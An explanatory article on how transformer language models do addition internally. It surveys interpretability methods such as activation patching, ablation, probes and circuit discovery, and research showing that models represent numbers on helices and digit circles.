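# How Transformer Language Models Do Arithmetic Internally

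## How a transformer answers an addition problem, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it predicts text better, and because text contains many sums, the network also gets better at completing them. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into it. Given "36+59=", a fairly small model such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 usually continues with "95" without first writing out any steps.

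Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a network's parameters and internal values, how it produces behaviour like this. Arithmetic has become one of its standard test cases because sums are easy to generate and mark, and because researchers can compare the model's method with the one people use. The methods found so far in general-purpose models look rather different from the human one.

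### Schoolbook carrying

Take 36+59. The method that schools teach starts in the right-hand column: 6+9=15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then comes the left-hand column: 3+5=8, plus the carried 1 makes 9. The answer is 95. With $a_1, a_0$ for the tens and ones digits of the first number, and $b_1, b_0$ for those of the second, a sum below 100 works out as

$$s_0 = (a_0+b_0) \bmod 10, \qquad c = \lfloor (a_0+b_0)/10 \rfloor, \qquad s_1 = a_1+b_1+c.$$

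The ones column comes first because the tens digit $s_1$ depends on its carry $c$. The method also requires storing the 5 and the 1 in the meantime, which a schoolchild does by writing them on paper.

### From tokens to an answer

Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. In Llama 3, any whole number from 0 to 999 is one token, so "36+59=" becomes four tokens (36, +, 59 and =), with a special start-of-text token in front. Developers choose how their models split numbers, and Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) point out in *All for One* that the Qwen and Gemma models split them into single digits. Most of the research on arithmetic uses models that keep small numbers whole, because the answer is then a single prediction.

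The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3-8B. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}.$$

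The term $a_t$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Each layer has multiple attention heads (Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each). For a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream. Because heads cannot draw on later positions, the vector at "36" never contains information about 59, but the vector at "=" can receive both numbers and the plus sign.

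The term $m_t$ comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the thousands of resulting values through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each of those intermediate values is a neuron. A neuron activates when the incoming vector matches its input weights, and adds its fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is.

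After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, here "=", and computes its dot product with each vocabulary token's output vector. Each dot product is that token's logit, the score used to compute its probability. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "95" exceeds that of "94" by $d$, then "95" is $e^d$ times as probable as "94".

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction, and it produces one token. When the whole answer is a single token, such as "95", the model can't write the 5 first and then work out the 9. It has to compute both digits within the same 32 layers and keep any intermediate results in its vectors. A model that writes one digit at a time gets a new forward pass for each digit, but it starts with the leftmost digit, which schoolbook addition produces last.

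### Patching and ablation

If the model's weights are public, a researcher can record every one of these internal values and overwrite any of them during a run. Activation patching replaces them with values from a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The clean run might use "36+59=" (answer 95) and the corrupted run "36+52=" (answer 88). The patched run repeats the corrupted one, but gives one component, such as the attention output of layer 15 at the "=" position, its value from the clean run. If the answer moves towards 95, that component matters.

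They recommend measuring the movement with the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit}(95) - \text{logit}(88)$, scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In a made-up example, the difference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3.5 in the patched run. Patching the component restores 7.5 of the 10 points lost, or 0.75.

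The method used to corrupt the prompt also affects the result. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, while others swap in a similar token. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can identify different components as important. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. On certain arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping could give the more concentrated result. They prefer swapping because noise may give the network inputs unlike anything it normally processes. Addition problems suit swapping well, since "36+52=" is as ordinary a prompt as "36+59=".

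The exchange can also run in the other direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which is not zero when a component's contribution depends on the rest of the network. Such interactions can easily arise in addition. For example, if the clean prompt is "36+59=" and the corrupted prompt is "14+18=", one head might carry the first number to the last position and another the second. Restoring only the first head gives the later layers 36 and 18, which do not add up to 95, so denoising shows little effect. Noising shows a large effect,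 because corrupting that same head in a clean run ruins the answer.

Path patching is a finer version, for cases where a component can influence the output by several routes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses a diagram of three nodes, in which A feeds B and also feeds C, which in turn feeds B. Changing A outright gives its total effect on B. Changing only the value that passes along the arrow from A to B gives the direct effect, and whatever runs through C is indirect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, measures the effect of a single connection, from component $i$ to component $j$, as a difference between two scores:

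$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} = M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{patched}}.$$

$M_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's score on the task in an ordinary run. $M_{\text{patched}}$ is its score on the same input when only that connection is directly set to a reference value.

A head that copies 59 to the "=" position might raise the logit of 95 directly, or it might only supply a number that later MLPs use to produce 95. Patching only the connection from the head to the logits tests for the direct effect. If 95 remains the top prediction, but patching the head's connections to the later MLPs changes the answer, the head is supplying a number to those MLPs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that only components at the last position can affect the output directly. Components at earlier positions, including heads, must act through at least one attention head.

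Papers define direct and indirect effects differently, and for arithmetic the difference is large. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching, holds the other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so a head's "direct" effect includes its effect through the MLPs. The supplier head in the example would therefore have a large direct effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how GPT-2 completes a date range with a later year, treats the MLPs as separate steps on the path, so the same kind of head would have an indirect effect.

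Ablation removes a component instead of swapping its value, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. An average over many additions keeps the information that the prompt is an addition but not the information about the 36 or the 59. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on three-digit sums with attention outputs set to zero from a chosen layer to the end. On sums that the intact model got right, removing attention from layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about 0, while removing it from layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. So after layer 17, the model no longer needs to copy information between tokens to finish the sum.

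If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may have been doing nothing, or others may have compensated for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for a layer that the experimenter has removed.

### Probes, circuits and their limits

A linear probe reads a model's internal activations without changing them. The researcher runs many additions through the model, stores the vector $h$ at some layer and position, and fits a matrix $W$ so that $Wh$ predicts some property of the sum. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses probes on column addition to estimate the column sum and the incoming carry behind each digit the model produces, whether or not the digit is correct. In the tens column of 36+59, the correct column sum is 8 and the incoming carry is 1.

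If the probe predicts well, the information is in the vector, but later parts of the network may not use it. The researcher fitted the probe, and the network may have no part that responds to the same direction. Addition makes the problem worse. Suppose the vector at "=" contains one direction along which the first number grows steadily and another for the second. A linear probe can then output 95 by adding the two coordinates itself, even though the network has so far only copied 36 and 59 to that position.

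The logit lens, also called early decoding, requires no fitting. It applies the model's own final scoring step to a vector from a middle layer, or to the output of a single head, and reports which token would score highest. It still can't show whether the model uses the information it finds. Mamidanna and colleagues found two late heads in Llama-3-8B (head 18 of layer 28 and head 3 of layer 26) whose outputs consistently decode to the correct answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that, for heads with the same two labels, the answer ranks first in 22% and 16% of cases, and that removing either head left accuracy at 1.000. Claims about use therefore rest on patching and ablation.

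The end product of all this is usually a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a task. Researchers can automate the search. The method ACDC, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, starts at the output and works backwards, patches each connection in turn, and deletes those whose effect stays below a threshold. To test what remains, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute the circuit's faithfulness:

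$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, $C$ is the circuit on its own, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all circuit components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. For additions with single-token answers in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 5% of the model's connections scored 0.92.

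A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still combine more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed additions half and half with an unrelated task, naming the object in a given box, and searched for a single circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on boxes. It combined parts of the two separate circuits, with 28% of its connections occurring in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A circuit found for addition could likewise combine different mechanisms, for instance one for sums with a carry and one for sums without. Their own check on this is mildly reassuring. In three of the five pairs of arithmetic variants they compared, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In the remaining two pairs, only one of the two circuits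 did.

### Where the answer comes together

Stolfo and colleagues gave the first account of how a sum travels through a general-purpose language model. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used numbers up to 300, which its tokenizer keeps whole. For each of the four operations they wrote six question templates and sampled 50 pairs of prompts per template. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their numbers. The researchers stored the output of every attention block and every MLP at every position for one prompt, put these outputs one at a time into the run on the other prompt, and measured what happened to the probabilities of the two answers. Their "indirect effect" of a component $z$ is

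$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right],$$

where $r$ is the answer to the stored prompt, $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that is running, and $P^*_z$ is the probability after the patch. (The word "indirect" means here that the change of numbers acts on the output through $z$.) If a patch from "36+59=" into "14+18=" lifts the probability of 95 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 32 from 0.6 to 0.4, the effect is (2+0.5)/2 = 1.25. The example also shows a weak point. A rise from a very small probability produces a large ratio. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the measurement with log probabilities and found the same components.

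The effect was concentrated in three places. One was the first-layer MLP at the positions of the two numbers, which is unsurprising, since those are the tokens that change. The other two were at the last position, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggested that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt, where MLPs turn them into the result.

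To check, they ran the experiment again with pairs that have different numbers but the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Components that carry the numbers should still matter here, but those that carry only the result should not, because the result no longer changes. The attention blocks kept their effect, while the late MLPs at the last position fell from 40.2% of the measured effect of all MLPs to 4.4%. Pythia 2.8B, the original LLaMA 7B and an arithmetic-tuned LLaMA called Goat showed the same drop, although the two LLaMA models were tested only on single-digit results.

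The late MLPs are not general machinery for outputting numbers either. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J retrieved a number from the prompt ("How many pens does Paul have?") and 4.2% when it answered factual questions. Within layer 19, the 400 most influential neurons for sums written in digits overlapped by 50% with those for sums written in words and by 22% with those for number retrieval. Their overlap with the neurons for factual questions was about what would be expected by chance.

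This is good evidence about location, but it leaves a lot open. GPT-J got only 69.3% of additions right, even with two solved examples in the prompt. The study also treated each attention block as a unit, so it could not identify which heads did the copying.

In September 2025, Mamidanna and colleagues studied how much of the network they could remove. Their main test case was $A+B+C$ in Llama-3-8B, with numbers from 0 to 100. Layers are numbered 0 to 31 here, as in their paper. The researchers rebuilt the forward pass in three stages.

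1. In the opening layers no position receives anything specific about the others. The researchers replace the vector at each position with its average over many prompts that have the same token there and other numbers elsewhere. In a two-number sum, the vector at "59" would still reflect a 59 in second place in an addition, but nothing about the 36. They call this context-aware mean ablation.
2. For a few layers, the last position may draw on all the others. The others may draw only on themselves.
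3. In the remaining layers the last position, too, works alone.

(All positions keep access to the start-of-text token in the later stages, because cutting it off wrecks the model for unrelated reasons.)

In Llama-3-8B, the first stage could last through layer 14, almost half the network, and the second needed only layers 15 and 16. The stripped-down model still got 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right. Mamidanna and colleagues call this percentage faithfulness. Rai and colleagues' score is based on logits, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

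| Prompt type (Llama-3-8B) | Accuracy of full model | Faithfulness of stripped-down model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| Word problem about cookies (addition) | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| Python program that prints a + b | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Surprisingly, the stripped-down model does worse on plain A+B than on A+B+C. This is probably because of the prompt's wording, since the same two-number sum written in words shows no drop. The last two rows show a real limit of the stripped-down model. When the sum is inside a story or a program, the full model relies on exchanges between tokens that the stripped-down model lacks.

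Very few heads in layers 15 and 16 do the copying. Removing 59 of the 64 from the stripped-down model left accuracy at 95.5%, and removing them from the otherwise intact model left it at 98.8%. Of the five remaining heads, one drew mainly on the first number, another on the second and another on the third, which fills the gap Stolfo and colleagues had left. In the stripped-down model, no position except the last receives a second number, so the model cannot compute $A+B$ at the position of $B$ and add $C$ later. It still loses hardly any accuracy, which rules out that method for these three-number prompts.

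The researchers give two reasons to think that this drastic intervention doesn't force the model into an unusual shortcut. Cutting the last position's access to the other tokens in layer 15 alone, in the full model, caused a large drop on every task they tried. The logit lens also showed the answer emerging at about the same depth (around layer 24) in the full and modified models. The result does depend on how the early layers are blocked. They tried four other methods, such as passing each token through on its own, and all of them brought faithfulness to zero. The early layers evidently do some processing common to all additions, which the averaging preserves.

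Yan's ablations in the same model fit this well. Yan found that the model needs no attention after layer 17, which matches the end of the copying stage in layer 16 because Yan numbers the layers from 1. Yan's patching experiments suggest an even narrower window. Up to layer 16 in Yan's count, overwriting all positions except the last with those of another sum made the model output the other sum's answer about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, overwriting just the last position did so every time. That would put the decisive copying in one layer, while Mamidanna and colleagues need two. The difference in prompts may explain this.

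The older models Pythia and GPT-J fit this pattern less well. Their early stage had to end sooner, copying took seven or eight layers, and their stripped-down versions kept only 62% and 65% of the correct two-number additions.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, April 2026) linked this arrangement to skill at addition. It compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which answered 97% of small additions (numbers and results up to 99) and 79% of larger ones (up to 520) correctly, with GPT-2 XL, which scored 8% and 0%. The researchers applied the logit lens to both models at the last position, after every attention block and every MLP.

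In GPT-NeoX, attention blocks and MLPs behaved differently. After the attention blocks in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, 87% to 99% of the probability was on number tokens. An operand was often the top token after some attention block (the first in 49% of prompts, the second in 45%), but never after an MLP. The correct result appeared after the late MLPs, around layers 35 to 40 of 44 for larger sums and from about layer 26 for smaller ones. In GPT-2 XL, the readings after attention and after MLPs were similar, and operands appeared after both. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a clear division of labour, with attention moving inputs and MLPs combining them, appears to be crucial for getting sums right.

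A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, also differs from GPT-NeoX in size and training data, so the missing division of labour might be a cause of its failure at arithmetic or another symptom of a weak model. The researchers also found that in 64% of prompts where GPT-NeoX showed an operand, it showed only one of the two. They suggest that the model treats one number as the argument of a function that it applies to the other. But the logit lens can show only what resembles an output token, so the second number may arrive in a form that the lens misses. In Llama-3-8B, Mamidanna and colleagues found separate heads for separate operands.

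Baeumel and colleagues ran a causal test by swapping attention outputs between prompts that differ in one operand or in the operator, and found that layers 12 to 19 matter most. Replacing the plus sign's contribution in layer 14 cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. They say this does not confirm that the later MLPs use the information that attention passes to them. The same-result control in GPT-J comes closer to showing this, because the late MLPs lost their influence when the two sums had the same answer.

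## How numbers are represented inside the model

Before attention can copy 36 and 59 to the "=" position, the model needs a vector for each number. Researchers have found that these vectors follow a regular arrangement, in which the numbers run along a line and go round several circles at the same time. The design of a transformer doesn't require this arrangement. The token "36" is just one entry in a vocabulary, with no built-in connection to "35" or "37", so a model could in principle learn a thousand unrelated vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 and memorise sums one at a time.

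### Circles and a line

An angle of $2\pi n/T$ radians places a number $n$ on a circle where positions repeat every $T$ numbers. The coordinates of $n$ on this circle are $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$. A Fourier feature with period $T$ is a pair of directions in the model's vector space along which the vector for $n$ has these coordinates. With $T=10$, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share a point.

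Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined four such circles with one straight direction. Their formula for the vector of a number $a$ is

$$h(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

$B(a)$ is a column of nine values, made up of the number itself and a cosine and sine for each period. The matrix $C$ is the same for every number, and each of its nine columns is a direction in the model's vector space. With a single circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase, and with several circles sharing one line, it describes a generalized helix.

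The two numbers from the running example have these positions:

| Component | 36 | 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 |
| Circle, T = 2 | 0° | 180° |
| Circle, T = 5 | 72° | 288° |
| Circle, T = 10 | 216° | 324° |
| Circle, T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° |

On the $T=10$ circle, adding 1 to a number moves it 36°, so the number 36 lies at 1,296°, which is three full turns plus 216°. The $T=2$ "circle" has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, and its sine is always zero.

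The three small circles together determine only the last digit. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 must end in 6. The circles for 2 and 5 therefore determine the digit, and the circle for 10 repeats the information. The three circles can't distinguish 36 from 6 or 96, which requires the line or the $T=100$ circle.

### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J.

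The researchers began by running the numbers 0 to 360 through GPT-J and applying a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. The transform breaks a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. The spectrum had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, whereas vectors with no periodic pattern would give a flat one. However, the peak at 2 disappears when the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. The researchers chose the period $T=100$ partly because that wave was strong and partly as a judgement call, since people count in base 10.

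The evidence for the line comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, the position along the first of these directions rises almost in proportion to the number. It jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different region. The helix therefore describes numbers below 100.

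To check whether the model uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. In a run on $a'+b$, they replaced the vector at $a'$ with the formula's value for $a$ and recorded the rise in the logit of the answer to $a+b$. For comparison, they patched in the full original vector for $a$, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no line, and a polynomial in $a$. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The figures below are for GPT-J, at whichever layer gave the largest effect.

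| Task | Full vector | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

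For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the full vector, against 73% for PCA. PCA is a strong baseline because it copies nine coordinates of the real vector, while the helix predicts everything from the number alone. Removing the line from the helix reduces the effect only slightly, from 7.21 to 6.83, so most of the effect comes from the circles. The polynomial, a smooth curve with no repeating part, does much worse.

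Several controls support the result. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Helices fitted on 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%. Removing the helix directions from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

On three of the other tasks, however, the helix performs worse than PCA. One of them is solving $x-a=0$, where the model only has to return $a$. On division by 5, the helix does no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors probably contain further structure that these tasks use and the formula omits.

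Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for a more exact shape in the same three models. They compared a line, a circle, a helix and other candidates by how well each explained the activations during addition and multiplication, with a smooth curve as the baseline. In all 338 comparisons where one shape had strong support, that shape was a ribbon or a torus, both refinements of the helix. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus combines two circles with different periods.

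A circle for the result's last digit may be a by-product of how the model represents the operands, since the last digit of 36+59 depends only on the 6 and the 9. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions belonging to such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases the evidence for the shape got no stronger, and they classed the shape as inherited from a related quantity. Inherited shapes still affected the output about as often as the others. The researchers measured only at the "=" position, where information about both operands is already present, so the results provide little evidence about the vector at "36" itself.

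### Digits and sizes

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe number vectors as one circle per decimal digit. In their scheme 36 has its tens digit, 3, at 108° on one circle and its last digit, 6, at 216° on another. They worked with Llama 3 8B and with Mistral 7B, which splits every number into single digits. For each digit position $i$ and each base $b$, they fitted a probe $P$ so that

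$$P\,h \approx \left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{b}\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the digit and $h$ the model's vector for the number. The angle of $Ph$ then gives the digit. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers below about 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. In base 10 the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over the layers from 3 upwards. Most other bases stayed below 20%. A single circle for the whole number (base 2000) succeeded in under 1% of cases.

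To find out whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should shift that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A similar edit along a straight direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly have some influence on the answer. To explain why most edits failed to produce the intended number, Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in a second form, or that some information leaves the number's position before layer 3, where they made the edit.

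The model's mistakes also look like errors in individual digits. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva give the example of a sum whose answer is 833, for which a model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, its accuracy was 94% when that was the units digit and 92% when it was the hundreds digit, although the same difference in the hundreds digit is a hundred times larger.

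Probing experiments suggest that language models encode a number's size linearly. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes to predict $\log_2$ of a number from the activations of two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, using numbers with 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true number.

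The high correlation is only weak evidence that the probe reads numbers precisely. The test numbers range from tens to billions, and if those of each length are spread evenly, a probe that detects only the number of digits already reaches an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.99. The probe on the earliest layer seems to do roughly this, since its predictions for numbers of the same length bunch together. Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations of layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction and got a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction carries information about size, but not how precise that information is.

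Each of these methods misses something that another finds. Zhu and colleagues' probe fits one direction along which size increases, so a circle can only appear as error around that line. Their more flexible neural-network probe did no better, which they interpreted as support for a linear code. But the last digit of a nine-digit number barely affects its logarithm, so detecting that digit would have done little to improve either probe's predictions.

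Levy and Geva's probes detect circles but can't distinguish a true tens-digit circle from the helix's $T=100$ circle. On the $T=100$ circle, the numbers 30 to 39 occupy the arc from 108° to 140.4°. If that arc is turned back by 16.2°, every number on it lies less than 18° from 108°, the point for a tens digit of 3, so rounding gives the right digit. The flipping experiment doesn't distinguish the two circles either, because half a turn of the $T=100$ circle also adds 50. The angle between 39 and 40 would distinguish them, since it is 36° on a tens-digit circle and only 3.6° on the $T=100$ circle. One result in GPT-J slightly favours the $T=100$ circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a $T=100$ helix without any numbers ending in 3, and 93 landed between 89 and 95.

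A helix fit has the opposite limitation, since it can only find periods the researcher chose to include. Patching shows how much of the model's behaviour those periods account for, and PCA gives some idea of what they miss.

Zhu and colleagues also found a clear case of information that the model holds but doesn't seem to use. Mistral reads 5678 digit by digit, and a probe at the "8" can estimate the whole number. But when they replaced the activation at the "8" in 5678+1234 with the one from the last digit of 9999, the model's answer changed from 6912 to 6913, as if only the 8 had become a 9.

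### Why the small circles matter

In principle the line alone could represent every number, and so could the $T=100$ circle for numbers below 100. But a network's vectors are never exact, so numbers that are close together are hard to tell apart. On a $T=100$ circle of radius 1, 36 and 37 are 3.6° apart, a distance of only 0.06. On circles of the same radius, they are 0.62 apart for $T=10$ and 2 apart, the full diameter, for $T=2$. In GPT-J the larger periods have larger circles, which makes up for some of the difference.

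Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line alone is enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They then added the line positions of two numbers and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Over the range 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, more than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

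A coarse scale and a fine one make up for each other's weaknesses. If noise on the line means a number could be anything from 33 to 39, and the $T=10$ circle shows that it ends in 6, the number must be 36. The line only has to be accurate to within about 5, and the circle to within 18°. Written digits have the same advantage, and Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the model's use of both scales to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules. They present the noise explanation as a conjecture, since the test covers one model at one layer.

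### Why unrelated models use the same periods

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, of eight models in the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they calculated how similar every number's vector is to every other number's, then compared these similarities between models. For every pair of models, the similarities matched better for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, although some Phi models matched less well than the rest. They also ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength and found that the 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the figure is a best case, but random tokens showed nothing similar.

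The pattern continues past the embeddings. In six models, Štefánik and colleagues used a probe made of sine waves to recover numbers in ordinary text about times, recipes, medicine and other topics. The probe was more than 90% accurate in most cases, and the main exceptions were in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers. A probe trained on artificial maths prompts did poorly on ordinary text, and most of the experiments described above used such prompts. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and were trained mainly on English.

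Agreement about which waves are strong may mean less than it appears to. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in language models that aren't transformers, and in older word-embedding methods such as GloVe. They also found them in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

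So a peak doesn't guarantee that a model has sorted numbers by last digit. Fu and colleagues prove this, and one of their constructions makes it easy to see. Give each number $n$ a position on a line,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

with $A=5$. If $B=0.03$, 36 is at 30.09 and 46 at 30.12, while 40 is far away at 0.12. Numbers with the same last digit form tight clusters. If $B=31$, 36 moves to 123, right beside 40 at 124, and 46 moves to 154. The clusters are gone, and the best linear classifier does barely better than guessing. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases. It measures only how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, and a group's average can be distinctive even when its members are scattered everywhere.

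The researchers therefore tested whether a linear probe could read $n \bmod T$ from the embedding. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (\text{accuracy} - 1/T)/(1 - 1/T)$, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. To see what determines whether the probe succeeds, they trained their own models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. A transformer reached a $\kappa$ of 85% for the last digit. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

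They then changed the text in ways that removed one kind of information at a time. All of these scores are for the last digit:

| Training text for the transformer | κ (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only 2 tokens visible at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

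The peaks remained after every change, including the last. How often each number appears is enough to produce them, but to form usable last-digit groups, the model must learn from the words and other numbers around each number.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how context could produce circular representations. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, and they prove that in word-embedding models this kind of regularity produces orderly shapes, such as a circle for the months. Their predictions also matched the representations in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months together. Numbers may acquire their circles in a similar way, although the paper's main examples are months,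 years and cities.

The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. Fu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch only on six-digit addition, using different bases. In base 10, the embeddings grouped numbers perfectly by their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the models learned no usable groups. The researchers think this is because 10 and 15 split into two factors with no common divisor greater than 1 (2×5 and 3×5), so the model can solve two small problems instead of one large one. The number 16 doesn't split that way. Results from three bases are limited evidence for this explanation.

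The LSTM and the transformer were trained on the same text, so the text alone doesn't explain why their results differed. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as a transformer's layers do, raised the LSTM's $\kappa$ for the last digit from chance to 39. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, also mattered. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW.

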